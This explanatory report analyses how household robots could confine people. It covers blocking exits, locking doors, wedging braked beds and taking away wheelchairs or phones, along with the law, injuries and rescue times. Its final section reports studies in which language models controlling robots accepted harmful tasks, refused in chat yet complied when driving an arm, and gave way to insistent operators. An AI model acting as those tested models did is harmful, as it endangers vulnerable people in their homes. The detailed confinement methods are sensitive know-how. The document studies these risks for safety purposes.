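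## Guarding an exit by moving, and closing the other ways out

A robot can keep someone in a room without constantly standing in the doorway, if it steps into the doorway whenever the person heads for it. Musk's reassurance that people could outrun his robot holds in an open field, where a slower robot never catches up. In a closed kitchen, a faster person may be able to stay out of the robot's reach by circling the table until she tires, but she is still confined to the room.

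### The race to the door

Suppose a person is a distance *d*<sub>P</sub> from the only door and moves at speed *v*<sub>P</sub>, while the robot is *d*<sub>R</sub> from it and moves at *v*<sub>R</sub>. The robot gets there first if

*d*<sub>R</sub> / *v*<sub>R</sub> < *d*<sub>P</sub> / *v*<sub>P</sub>

If a woman is sitting 5 m from the one open door in a living room and can average 2.5 m/s on the way there, she needs 2 seconds to reach it. A robot 1.5 m from the door, walking at the 1.2 m/s that Figure gives for Figure 03, needs 1.25 seconds, so it gets there first at less than half her speed. To get there before the robot, she would have to average more than 4 m/s, which few people could do from a standing start and fewer still from a seat.

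A person who is twice as fast as the robot reaches the door first only if she starts less than twice as far from it as the robot does. The same robot gets there before an older man who walks with a frame at 0.5 m/s, even if it starts twice as far from the door as he does. A robot already at the door can block it without moving.

Unlocking a door can take her longer than running to it. Suppose she gets out of the living room ahead of the robot and runs 8 m down the hall to the front door in 3.2 seconds, then needs 5 seconds to turn the key and open the door. The robot can walk 9.8 m in those 8.2 seconds, so it reaches her before she is out even if it started 1.5 m behind her.

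Losing the race does not settle the matter, since she may still be able to push the robot aside.

### Two exits

A second exit helps the person a great deal. Let the two exits be 2*a* apart, with the person at the midpoint and the robot *x* from one exit and *y* from the other. We ignore the robot's width and reach for now.

1. To cover both exits, the robot needs *x*/*v*<sub>R</sub> ≤ *a*/*v*<sub>P</sub> and *y*/*v*<sub>R</sub> ≤ *a*/*v*<sub>P</sub>.
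2. Adding these gives *x* + *y* ≤ 2*a* × *v*<sub>R</sub>/*v*<sub>P</sub>.
3. But *x* + *y* is at least 2*a*, wherever the robot stands, so *v*<sub>R</sub> ≥ *v*<sub>P</sub>.

A slower robot therefore always leaves her one exit that she can reach first, wherever she stands on the shortest path between the exits. If the two speeds are equal, the robot could cover both exits only from the spot where she is standing.

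A robot that can block an exit from a distance *w* needs only (*a* − *w*)/*a* of her speed. With a reach of 0.7 m, that is 77 percent if the exits are 6 m apart and 53 percent if they are 3 m apart, so two doors close together protect her much less than a front door and a back door.

The speed the robot needs also depends on where she starts. Suppose two doors are 3 m apart in the same wall, with the robot midway between them. If she is 4 m back from the wall and about 4.3 m from each door, the robot can cover both at 35 percent of her speed, even without any reach. She would do better to walk towards the wall before running for a door. If she starts running half a metre from the wall, the robot would need 95 percent of her speed, but by then she is close enough for it to grab her.

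### Pursuit games

Mathematicians study contests like this as *differential games*, in which players move continuously and try to thwart each other. *Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space* (2021) credits Rufus Isaacs with founding the theory and describes his target-guarding problem, in which an attacker tries to reach an area on a plane and an equally fast defender tries to catch the attacker first. Both can change direction instantly.

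Isaacs solved the problem geometrically, using the line of points equally far from both players. The defender can reach any point on his own side of the line first, so if the whole target lies on that side, the attacker cannot reach it.

If the defender is slower, the line becomes a circle around him. A robot that is 3 m from a woman and moves at half her speed can get to any point before she does within a circle 4 m across, which extends from 1 m in front of the robot to 3 m behind it. That circle covers a large part of an ordinary living room, and the robot can reach any door inside it first.

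*Optimal Strategies for Guarding a Compact and Convex Target Set* (2021) later extended the problem to other shapes, with a complete solution for any target that has a smooth edge and no dents or gaps. The solution doesn't cover a flat with two separate exits, because there is a gap between the doors.

In *perimeter defence*, defenders move along a boundary and try to catch intruders before they reach it. A robot that patrols the walls of a room faces much the same problem, except that the person comes from inside. Otte and Groß (2026), in *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder*, analyse several defenders against one attacker. Their formulas include the length of the perimeter, the speeds of the defenders and the attacker, the number of defenders and the size of the region each one covers, which corresponds to a robot's reach. Extra robots can make up for low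 speed, to the point that none has to move if one is parked at each exit.

These games leave out much of what happens in a home. Isaacs's players run in straight lines over empty ground, but a robot may have to go around a sofa that a teenager can jump over. According to *Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games* (2019), numerical tools can solve the game for one attacker and one defender even in complicated surroundings. Stairs are harder to include because they stop a wheeled robot and may injure a person who runs on them.

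Many of the models also assume that every player knows where all the others are and what they are doing, as *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Agent Perimeter Defense* (2023) points out. A real robot detects a change of direction late, so a person can fool it with a feint. Suppose it takes 0.4 seconds to react. If she heads for the left-hand door, draws the robot that way and then turns back, it keeps going the wrong way for 0.4 seconds and needs another 0.4 to get back to where it was. At 2.5 m/s, she gains 2 m in those 0.8 seconds.

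The games usually end when the defender catches the attacker. In a hallway, a person the robot has caught can still struggle and may push past it. Most of the factors the games leave out would help a fit, quick-witted adult but do little for someone who is slow, confused or unsteady, and the robot would usually reach the exit before that person anyway.

### Closing, locking and taking things away

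If a robot locks the back door of a home with two exits, only one exit is left. It could do this long before anyone tries to leave, so its walking speed would not matter.

Closing a door takes little force. To swing a 20 kg door shut in three seconds, a robot has to push at the handle with about 2 N, plus enough to overcome the resistance of the hinges and latch. American accessibility rules cap the force for opening most interior hinged doors at 5 pounds (22 N) in the buildings they cover. If a lock's inside knob has a radius of 1.5 cm and takes 0.3 newton-metres to turn, the robot needs to apply 20 N at the knob's edge. It can operate an electronic lock by wireless command, without applying any force.

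The person may need far more force to undo what the robot did than the robot used to do it. The table gives rough values, assuming rolling resistance of 1.5 percent of weight and a friction coefficient of 0.5 for the braked wheels.

| What the robot does | Force it needs | What the person needs to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a 20 kg door | 2 N plus friction | To reach and work the handle |
| Turns a lock and keeps the key | 20 N | The key, or enough force to break the door |
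| Rolls a 150 kg care bed against an inward-opening door and sets the brakes | 22 N, plus the push on the brake pedal | 736 N, or to release the brakes |
| Rolls away an empty 15 kg wheelchair | 2 N | To cross the room without it |
| Carries off a 2.5 kg walking frame | 25 N | To walk to it without support |
| Puts a 200 g phone on a high shelf | 2 N | To stand up and reach it |

All the forces listed for the robot are below NEO's arm payload of about 80 N, and even the basic G1 could carry the walking frame with both arms. None of these acts involves touching a person, so the contact limits do not apply.

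A force limit on the robot offers no protection here, because the robot needs only 22 N to move the bed on its wheels, and the brakes then hold it with more than thirty times that force. The average man pushes with 624 N when his feet are braced, so he could not slide the bed away. A rubber wedge works similarly on a door that opens away from the person. When the person pushes, the door rides up the wedge and presses it harder against the floor.

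Whether a closed door confines someone depends largely on which side the controls are on. A bolt that turns from inside the flat confines only people who cannot reach it, grip it or understand it. An unlocked door stops a toddler who is too short to reach the handle, and it might stop someone with severe arthritis, even if the robot only shut it.

Taking away a mobility aid confines a person even when the door is open. If a man cannot walk and his wheelchair is 3 m away, he has to crawl to it and climb in. Being able to overpower the robot would not help him, because he is not struggling against it. In tests, language models have agreed to take such aids away from their users.

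Most people can leave a house without a phone, but for a woman who has fallen and can't get up, calling for help may be the only way out. If so, a robot that moves her phone from the carpet beside her to a shelf keeps her on the floor.

A robot could do any of these things while tidying up. It might fold a wheelchair and put it in the hall cupboard without considering who needs it and when.

### False imprisonment

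A court can find that someone was falsely imprisoned even if they were uninjured. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (Jalloh) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020), Lady Hale described the essence of imprisonment as "being made to stay in a particular place by another person". She said this could be done with locks and bars, by guards who would stop the person if he tried to leave, or by threats of force or legal action.

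In that case, the immigration authorities had ordered a man to stay at home from 11 pm to 7 am. He wore an electronic tag and faced a fine or prison if he disobeyed, but nobody locked him in or stood guard. The curfew lasted 891 days, and on 37 occasions he stayed away for the whole night. The court still found that he was imprisoned whenever he obeyed, and a lower court had awarded him £4,000. A robot that moves to the door whenever someone heads for the door does more to keep them in than the tag did.

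Whether there is another way out also matters in law. The government's lawyer cited a 1699 case in which a judge ruled that locking one of a room's two doors was not false imprisonment, even though leaving by the other meant trespassing through someone else's room. The man's lawyer argued that an unreasonable way out, such as jumping from a first-floor window, does not count, and that a few seconds of confinement are enough. These were only the lawyers' arguments, but the court itself did distinguish the curfew from an 1845 case in which police blocked a man's path along one side of Hammersmith Bridge and he could still have crossed by the roadway. A robot that blocks the front door probably does not imprison someone who can easily leave by the back.

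The definition also requires another person to do the confining. The court quoted a textbook's description of an act that "directly and intentionally (or possibly negligently) causes the confinement". A son who tells a robot to keep his father indoors may well fit that description. If a software fault freezes the robot in the doorway, the father is just as unable to leave, but it is much less clear whom he could sue.

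### Restraint and seclusion in care

Care rules depend less on intent. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025) is guidance for inspectors of American nursing homes from the federal agency that runs Medicare. It defines a physical restraint as anything that is attached or adjacent to the resident's body, that the resident cannot remove easily, and that restricts freedom of movement or normal access to the body. Holding someone with one's hands counts, and so does a restraint that staff apply by accident.

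"Easily" in this guidance means that the resident can remove the device intentionally and "in the same manner as it was applied by the staff". A lap belt is therefore a restraint only for a resident who cannot undo the buckle. By the same reasoning, if a nurse uses a spoken command to make a robot lay its arm across a resident's lap, the resident should be able to send the arm away with a spoken command. Wrenching the arm aside would not be removing it in the same manner.

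Some of the guidance's examples of restraint involve hardly any force. Staff restrain a resident if they put her chair so close to a wall that she cannot get up, or if she is afraid to move because an alarm would go off.

A robot in a doorway is not next to anyone's body, so it would instead fall under the rules on seclusion. A separate CMS memo defines seclusion as "the involuntary confinement of a person alone in a room or area" that the person is prevented from leaving. A resident shut in with only a robot would presumably still count as alone under this definition.

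Inspectors have cited nursing homes for involuntary seclusion when human staff did similar things. The compliance consultant Linda Elizaitis lists cases in an article from AAPC. In one, a staff member put a chair in the doorway of an activity room and sat in it while two residents were inside. In another, someone responded to a resident's call light by shutting it in a drawer, which is close to putting a phone out of reach.

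The seclusion rules do not require an injury either. In the 2022 edition of its nursing-home guidance, CMS gives the example of an aide who leaves a wheelchair user in an unused shower room and waits outside until he stops insulting her. CMS classes this as a violation without actual harm, but it bars inspectors from giving any case of involuntary seclusion the lowest severity grade.

English law defines restraint broadly in the care of people who cannot make a decision for themselves. Under section 6 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 (*Section 5 acts*), a carer restrains a person, P, if he "restricts P's liberty of movement, whether or not P resists". How hard the person could have pushed is therefore irrelevant. Care England's *Care Planning Tool* applies this definition to a locked front door, which restrains anyone who does not have the key or the code. The Act allows restraint if the carer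 reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to the person and the response is proportionate, so a locked door can be lawful.

*Deprivation of liberty* under the European Convention on Human Rights is harder to establish and requires the state to be directly or indirectly responsible. In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* overruled a 2014 test based only on whether a person was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Courts must now weigh all the circumstances, including how long the measures last and whether the person is content with them. The judges thought that someone living in their own home as they wish is less likely to meet the definition. A household robot might therefore imprison its owner under the ordinary law without depriving him of liberty under the Convention.

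The judges also agreed with a legal scholar that "Mere inability is not lack of freedom", so a woman who is too ill to leave her bed is not deprived of liberty just because she cannot get up. They called any duty on the state to provide a wheelchair "a wholly different point". They did not discuss taking away a wheelchair that a person already uses, but their reasoning suggests that this would deprive her of liberty, because she could have left with the chair and whoever moved it stopped her.

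## What changes when restraint lasts for minutes or hours

The strength figures used so far describe efforts of a few seconds. Muscles tire within a minute or two of hard work, but the hold of a brake, a lock or a fallen robot's weight does not weaken. A person may therefore be strong enough to escape at first but too tired two minutes later.

An endurance curve shows how long someone can keep up a steady force, given as a share of the most they can exert. Walter Rohmert, a German work physiologist, published an early version decades ago. Bernard (2012), in *Static Work*, a guide to designing jobs with steady effort, gives a formula attributed to him for forces between 40 and 100 percent of the maximum:

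*t* = −1.5 + 2.1/*x* − 0.6/*x*² + 0.1/*x*³

Here *x* is the share of the maximum and *t* is the time in minutes. Suppose a woman can pull with 250 N, close to the average for women whose bodies are supported, and has to keep pulling with 150 N. Then *x* is 0.6 and she lasts about 48 seconds. Because Rohmert's volunteers probably continued to exhaustion, Bernard shortens all the times by 10 percent, a figure he calls arbitrary. That would give her 43 seconds.

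*A motor unit-based model of muscle fatigue* (Potvin and Fuglevand, 2017) calculates endurance by simulating a muscle with 120 motor units, each made up of a nerve cell and the fibres it controls. The strongest units tire fastest, so a hard effort uses up much of the muscle's force early. The table applies both methods to the same woman.

| Steady pull | Share of her maximum | Rohmert's formula | Potvin and Fuglevand's model |
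|---|---|---|---|
| 38 N | 15% | outside its range | 774 s |
| 50 N | 20% | outside its range | 512 s |
| 125 N | 50% | 66 s | 96 s |
| 200 N | 80% | 23 s | 15 s |

In experiments, people held 15 percent of their maximum for an average of 884 seconds, somewhat longer than the model predicts. The two methods also differ noticeably, so the 48 seconds could easily be 30 or 70.

She does no better by pulling as hard as she can. In four experiments that Potvin and Fuglevand compared, maximal force fell by half in about 61 seconds on average. If her pull halved in the same time at a constant rate, it would drop from 250 to 150 N in about 49 seconds. In the one experiment that continued for 200 seconds, about a quarter of the original force remained, which for her would be just over 60 N.

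Endurance matters only if she has to keep pulling. If the hold opens as soon as she pulls with more than 150 N, she can get free in the first second. If a 30 kg robot holds her by the wrist and slides when pulled with about 147 N, she can drag it towards the front door. If walking tires her no faster than standing still, she could keep pulling for 48 seconds and cover about 14 m at 0.3 m/s. If she spends the first half minute trying to pry its fingers open with the same arm, she might get only a third as far.

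Weaker people also tire sooner against the same resistance. If a robot resists with 80 N, roughly NEO's arm payload, the average seated man has to use 40 percent of his one-arm pulling strength and lasts about 93 seconds. The average seated woman has to use 75 percent of hers and lasts about 28 seconds.

How long a person can push back also depends on which joint she uses. Frey Law and Avin (2010), in *Endurance time is joint-specific*, combined 369 results from 194 publications. The ankle tired most slowly, followed by the trunk, the grip, the elbow and the knee, and the shoulder tired fastest. Someone who holds a robot's arm away from her body with an outstretched arm therefore relies on her shoulder, and she could probably last longer by leaning against the robot's arm.

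Another meta-analysis, Avin and Frey Law's *Age-Related Differences in Muscle Fatigue Vary by Contraction Type*, found that older adults could sustain a given share of their maximum force for longer than younger adults. But their maximum is lower, so resisting the same force takes a larger share of it. The advantage also disappeared when the task involved movement, as dragging a robot does.

### Resting between attempts

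A person who stops pulling recovers quickly at first. Vernillo, Khassetarash and colleagues (2020), in *Use of transcranial magnetic stimulation to assess relaxation rates*, had twelve men push with one leg as hard as they could for two minutes. Their force fell from 554 to 165 N, then recovered to 511 N, or 92 percent of its starting value, eight minutes later. If the woman's pull recovered similarly, she could overcome the 150 N hold again after resting for eight minutes or less.

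Short rests also help a person struggle for longer. *Mathematical Models of Localized Muscle Fatigue* (Rashedi and Nussbaum, 2015) lists four experiments in which people gripped in bursts. In one, they squeezed at half their maximum for 13 seconds, then rested for 7, and kept this up for an average of 502 seconds. That is at least five times as long as either method in the table predicts for continuous effort. But at 80 percent of maximum, people who rested half the time lasted only about a minute.

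People seem to have a level of force that they can reach again and again. Kellawan and Tschakovsky (2014), in *The Single-Bout Forearm Critical Force Test*, asked ten healthy men to squeeze as hard as possible for one second in every three. Their force declined for seven to nine minutes and then levelled off at an average of 276 N. Seven of them later repeated the exercise at fixed target forces. Six lasted the full 20 minutes at 10 percent below their own level, but only one did at 10 percent above it.

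If pulling works like gripping, a person who struggles for several minutes can no longer escape a hold somewhat stronger than this level, unless they take a much longer break. A man's maximum grip did not reliably predict the level at which his force settled.

Rests are useful only if the person keeps the progress she has made. A woman working her wrist out of a ring of robot fingers can pause with her hand partly through, but a woman lifting a robot arm off her trapped forearm has to start again each time she lets it down.

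### How long the robot can hold on

Electric motors can't sustain their highest torque either, because they heat up. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat produced in its windings grows with the square of the current. Makers therefore distinguish *peak torque*, which a motor can deliver briefly, from *continuous torque*, which it can deliver without overheating.

For a motor that starts cold, a simple model gives the time until it reaches its temperature limit:

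*t* = *T* × ln(*r*² / (*r*² − 1))

Here *r* is the torque divided by the continuous torque, and *T* is the motor's thermal time constant, the time it takes to reach about 63 percent of its final temperature rise. The cycloidal leg actuator resists about 125 N continuously and 300 N at its peak, where *r* is 2.4. With an assumed *T* of five minutes, it could resist 300 N for 57 seconds.

A motor overheats after about as long as a person can keep struggling, but the person usually tires first. If the woman pulls with 150 N, *r* is 1.2 and the motor reaches its limit after almost six minutes, whereas she is exhausted after 48 seconds. A motor that only resists her pull cools whenever she rests, but one that has to squeeze her the whole time, as with flat pads that rely on friction, heats up even when she keeps still. The overheated robot wrists in the *FALCON* tests suggest that small motors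 are the most likely to fail.

The robots' batteries last longer than a person can keep struggling. iFixit, a repair website, lists a capacity of 842 watt-hours and a run time of four hours for NEO, which implies an average power of about 210 watts. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* gives 2.3 kilowatt-hours and five hours "at peak performance" for Figure 03, which implies about 460 watts. These are the makers' own figures, and a robot standing in a doorway may use less power than one doing chores.

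The table compares how long different kinds of restraint could last. The first two rows are based on the motor in the example because the payloads and run times of these humanoids don't show how much force their arms can sustain.

| What keeps the person in place | What limits the robot | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Motor at peak torque, 300 N at 30 cm | Heat | About a minute |
| Motor at continuous torque, 125 N at 30 cm | Battery | Hours |
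| Robot standing in the doorway | Battery | Four or five hours per charge |
| Braked arm, or fingers that outside force cannot turn | Nothing | Until someone releases it |
| Limp robot lying on the person | Nothing | Until someone moves it |
| Locked door or braked bed | Nothing | Until someone opens or moves it |

All but the first of these could last an hour. The longest-lasting restraints use no energy, so limiting motor force does little to shorten them.

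### Lasting pressure on skin and muscle

The pressure limits are based on short tests. Much lower pressures can injure a person if they last for hours, because they squeeze the blood vessels and deform the cells beneath the skin. The resulting pressure sore may begin deep in the muscle.

Researchers describe the danger of sustained pressure with a curve of pressure against time. *A pressure monitoring approach for pressure ulcer prevention* gives an S-shaped curve based on rat muscle, with a lower limit that tissue can bear indefinitely and an upper limit above which damage is immediate. Between the two, higher pressure kills cells sooner. *Ambient Pressure Changes as an Unrecognized Risk Factor for Pressure Ulcer Development*, which applies such a curve to wheelchair seat cushions, puts the limits at about 0.9 and 3.2 N/cm² on the skin. The robot standard permits at least 180 N/cm² on the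 forearm, 56 times the upper limit.

The upper value can't be right for brief contact. The Mainz volunteers briefly bore far higher pressures before feeling pain, and a 60 kg person standing on 200 cm² of sole puts about 2.9 N/cm² on their feet without harm. The lower value is more relevant to a long hold, although it also comes from rats. The cushion study presents its results as indicative, but the curve as more likely to understate the risk to people than to exaggerate it.

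Other experiments also produced damage between these limits. In *Pressure Combined with Ischemia/Reperfusion Injury Induces Deep Tissue Injury*, researchers put 230 g on one square centimetre of a rat's limb muscle (about 2.3 N/cm²) for two hours, then removed the weight for half an hour. After repeated cycles, the muscle fibres had begun to break down, most visibly near bone. A robot that loosens its grip every two hours might therefore still injure someone, particularly because blood returning to starved tissue can itself do harm.

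The exact threshold for muscle cell death is uncertain. *An ex vivo animal model* reports no clear outcome for some combinations of pressure and time in tests on muscle outside the body. One sample survived 90 minutes at about 2.1 N/cm², although the fitted curve predicted cell death. The researchers excluded it as an outlier, but they had tested only one sample for each combination.

When a hold lasts, the area of contact matters a great deal. If a robot's padded hand presses on 80 cm² of forearm with the permitted 160 N, the pressure is 2 N/cm², well inside the range that becomes dangerous with time. To stay below 0.9 N/cm², the pad would have to cover 178 cm². A limp 30 kg robot lying across a woman's thighs would need 327 cm² of perfectly even contact to stay below the same pressure, which is slightly more than half a sheet of A4 paper. A stiff robot with a few hard edges would touch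 much less of her, so the pressure would be higher.

Her body also presses on the floor, and no contact limit covers that pressure. If 300 N of her and the robot's combined weight passes through 100 cm² at the back of her pelvis, where bone lies just under the skin, the pressure there is 3 N/cm². A pinned person can't relieve it by shifting her weight every few minutes, as someone free to move does without thinking.

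Prolonged pressure can also injure nerves where they run close to bone. People who fall asleep with an arm over the back of a chair can wake up unable to lift the hand, because the chair has pressed on a nerve in the upper arm. A robot that holds an upper arm against a bed rail could press on the same nerve.

### Injuries and deaths under restraint in care

Hospitals and nursing homes have long used belts, straps and bed rails, most often to prevent falls (Scalise, Cordasco and colleagues, 2022, *Hospital Restraints*). A household robot that holds someone down may well do so for the same reason. Harm from these restraints is recorded mostly in case reports. Scalise and colleagues describe a man with Down syndrome whom staff at a psychiatric clinic found dead between his bed and the floor, with a restraint still on him. They attribute his death to asphyxia and note that few studies exist.

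*Physical Harm and Death in the Context of Coercive Measures*, a systematic review, lists several small series:

| What happened | Cases | Strength of the link to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Strangulation or suffocation in belts, bed restraints or bed rails | 7, 6, 5 and 3 deaths in four series | Direct physical cause |
| Blood clots in the lungs after mechanical restraint | 7 patients in two series, 6 of whom died | Plausible, but other causes are possible |
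| Death after physical restraint in police custody | 11 and 21 deaths in two series | Disputed |

The first row contains up to 21 deaths, but three of the four series come from Germany, so some deaths may be counted more than once. In these cases the restraint itself blocked the person's breathing or blood flow. A belt can do this without pulling, because a confused patient who slides off the mattress is pressed against it by her own weight. A robot arm locked across a bed could catch her in the same way.

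The clots are harder to attribute to restraint. Lying still for a long time slows the blood in the legs, which makes a clot more likely, but illness, drugs and dehydration can contribute too. Neither series has a comparison group of similar, unrestrained patients. The custody deaths raise the same dispute as the Swedish ones.

None of these series shows how often restraint kills. The number of people restrained is large but uncertain. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes*, a review of empirical studies, found rates from 1.9 percent in the United States to 84.5 percent in Spain. With so many people restrained, only a small fraction can have died from it, although staff may not have recognised or reported every death. The review also credits a 1987 US law with helping to reduce restraint there.

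Human carers can check on a restrained patient and undo a strap. If a robot holds someone in an otherwise empty house, it may be the only thing there that could detect a change in her breathing or colour.

### How long it takes for help to arrive

The best evidence on how long people go undiscovered at home comes from falls. Fleming and Brayne (2008, *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*) followed 110 people over 90 in and around Cambridge, England, for a year and recorded 265 falls. In 143 of those falls, the person was alone and could not get up without help.

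| Time on the floor | Falls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 25 | 17% |
| 5 minutes to 1 hour | 68 | 48% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 14 | 10% |
| Over 2 hours | 26 | 18% |
| Unknown | 10 | 7% |

These figures include falls in care homes, where staff were usually nearby. Among people living in ordinary homes, at least 42 percent of such falls left the person on the floor for an hour or more. The participants were very old, and a third had severe cognitive impairment, so younger people who live alone might get help sooner.

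People who lay on the floor for an hour or more after a fall had more serious injuries and more hospital admissions for falls. Fleming and Brayne point out that an injury can cause a long wait as well as result from one. *Concept of the term long lie*, a review of research on such waits, lists complications including dehydration, infections and rhabdomyolysis, in which damaged muscle releases its contents into the blood. All of these can happen without a robot, but the weight of a robot on the person would make the muscle damage more likely.

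Many of the Cambridge participants had an alarm button to call for help, but in most of the long waits nobody used it. Some thought the alarm was irrelevant to them or worried about their independence, and others had practical difficulties. People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of a long wait, after adjustment for age, sex and mobility. If a robot is holding a person's arms, they may be unable to press a button.

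Alarms bring help quickly when people use them and someone is on call. *Fall incidents unraveled* analyses video of 26 falls by three frail older people. When they used an alarm, they took 70 seconds on average to raise it, and staff arrived eight minutes later. They spent an average of 11 minutes on the floor when they used an alarm and 28 minutes when they were alone and did not use one, but with so few falls the difference could be due to chance.

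Without an alarm, a trapped person may have to wait for a visitor. If a daughter comes once a day and the robot traps her father at a random moment, he waits 12 hours on average and up to 24. With weekly visits, the average is three and a half days. A neighbour who expects a phone call from him every morning could shorten the wait considerably if she comes round when he doesn't call.

A trapped person can't rely on the robot's battery running out. A flat battery doesn't release a brake, open a lock or remove the robot's weight, and the robot may recharge before it runs out. 1X advertises that NEO plugs itself in when it needs to, and the specifications list six minutes of charging for each hour of use. After four hours in a doorway, NEO would have to leave for about 24 minutes. If the socket is not beside the door, that is long enough for anyone who can walk to get out.

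Figure 03 might not have to leave to recharge. Notebookcheck reports that it charges through its feet at 2 kilowatts while standing on a mat. That is more than four times its average consumption, so with the mat in the doorway, it could stay there for as long as the house has electricity. Even if the person inside could switch off the mat at the fuse box, they might have to wait five hours for the battery to run down.

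## Whether AI systems that drive robots would restrain someone

Faults aside, a household robot would hold or confine a person only if three largely independent conditions were met. The AI system that drives it would have to choose an action that restrains the person, the robot would need the skill to carry out that action, and the force limit would have to allow it.

The evidence on whether AI systems would choose to restrain someone comes from tests in which researchers give a system a request or a task and record what it does. None of these tests involves a robot acting on its own aims. In 2026, software agents took unauthorised actions, including break-ins at outside companies during security tests. Nobody can therefore rule out that a robot would restrain someone without being asked, but those incidents don't show how likely this is.

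### Requests to take a wheelchair or block someone's way

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested four chatbots available in December 2023 by having them label tasks for a robot as acceptable or unacceptable. The list included 31 harmful tasks. HuggingChat accepted 10 of these, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) accepted 8, Google's Gemini accepted 3, and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids without permission, which can confine anyone who needs them to move.

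Each chatbot judged each task only once under these conditions, no robot took part, and the models are long out of date. Hundt said in a Carnegie Mellon University statement that refusing harmful commands is not something "these robots can reliably do right now" (Lindahl, 2025). The tests can't show that this is true of robots running on newer models.

Newer models may still refuse a harmful act when it is named but accept an instruction that describes it without naming it. All four chatbots rejected "sexual predation" by name, but two of them accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A robot might likewise refuse to imprison its owner but agree to stand in the doorway until six o'clock.

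In a much larger test, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) gave 72 language models 270 harmful instructions for a robot in a simulated hospital room. Some called for physical abuse, such as pushing a patient forcefully out of bed. Others called for obstruction, such as standing in front of a nurse to keep her from reaching a patient. Each model could refuse or choose from 11 robot skills, and another model judged whether the response violated American principles of medical ethics.

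On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4 percent of cases. The median violation rate was 23.7 percent for proprietary models and 72.8 percent for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models followed plausible-sounding instructions, such as adjusting a medical device or delaying an emergency response, more often than openly destructive ones. An instruction to keep an old man in his room "so he doesn't wander" would also sound plausible.

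### Refusing in text and acting with an arm

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five tasks, including stabbing a baby doll and putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 percent of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18 to 25 percent of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on how they gave it commands.

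The researchers then ran six of the models on the real robot. The models refused 18 percent of the 612 trials in which they chose positions for the grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its trials on the robot.

The timing of the refusals matters because restraint can begin as help. Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first camera image. Sun and colleagues suggest that models check for harm once at the start and rarely again. Such a robot would be badly suited to helping a man out of his armchair if he changed his mind halfway, because nothing was wrong when it took hold of his arm.

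*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a different pattern. Alt gave six models instructions that sounded harmless but were dangerous because of something in the scene, such as moving a knife when the only free surface was a child's toy box. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 percent when the models answered a question in chat to 47 percent when they controlled a simulated robot arm, but the increase occurred only in the three open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2 to 80 percent. OpenAI's two models never exceeded 10 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 percent.

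These results are hard to reconcile, since both studies included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Every proprietary model that Sun and colleagues tested refused less often once it controlled the robot. Alt gave the models ready-made skills and input that revealed the hazard, whereas Sun and colleagues' models usually had to recognise objects on camera. However, telling those models what the objects were did not make them refuse more often. Differences in the tasks may explain the gap, but neither study can show whether they do.

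Alt also tested whether models that refused a request would give way when a simulated operator insisted. The operator first offered reassurance, then claimed authority and responsibility, and finally repeated the request. Models gave way about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat. A son who says that he is responsible for his father and that the door must stay blocked would apply the same kind of pressure. Understanding the danger might not stop a model from complying, because in 73 percent of the unsafe episodes the model had flagged the hazard before acting.

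Some robots use models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) reports tests of thirteen such models on scenes that included direct harm to a hand or a person. Ten model families produced an unsafe action every time under the strictest criterion. That criterion counts nearly any movement as unsafe, perhaps even movement away from the person, so the figure may overstate the danger. The result still suggests that many of these models hardly ever respond to a harmful instruction by keeping still.

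Developers can give the model a safety policy to follow. *LEASH* (2026) reports that adding one cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of harm in simulation from 11.23 percent to zero. But Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the policy in some runs, and Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 38.46 percent of its runs on a physical robot, partly because its movements were unstable.

### Force on wrists and necks

*On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025) came closer to testing restraint, by prompting three vision-language models to decide how much force a robot should apply to a person's body. These models take both images and text as input. Each model received a picture of the scene and had to give a *wrench* (six numbers for the push and twist in three directions) and how long to apply it.

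Three of the tasks were harmful: breaking a wrist, strangling a neck and stabbing a man. The other three were setting a dislocated wrist, massaging a neck and making the first cut of a stomach operation. In half of the 1,800 queries, the researchers added a safeguard to the prompt. They quoted Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being and told the model to stop if its answer might break it. The table shows how often each model gave a wrench larger than a set threshold.

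| Model | Harmful tasks, no safeguard | Harmful tasks, safeguard | Helpful tasks, no safeguard | Helpful tasks, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84% | 27% | 75% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 32% | 44% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 0% | 31% | 18% |
| Average | 53% | 19% | 50% | 38% |

The safeguard reduced both harmful and helpful answers, but by different amounts in different models. GPT-4.1 Mini gave far fewer harmful answers, and its rate of helpful answers fell by only three percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving harmful answers, but it also refused or held back on most of the helpful tasks.

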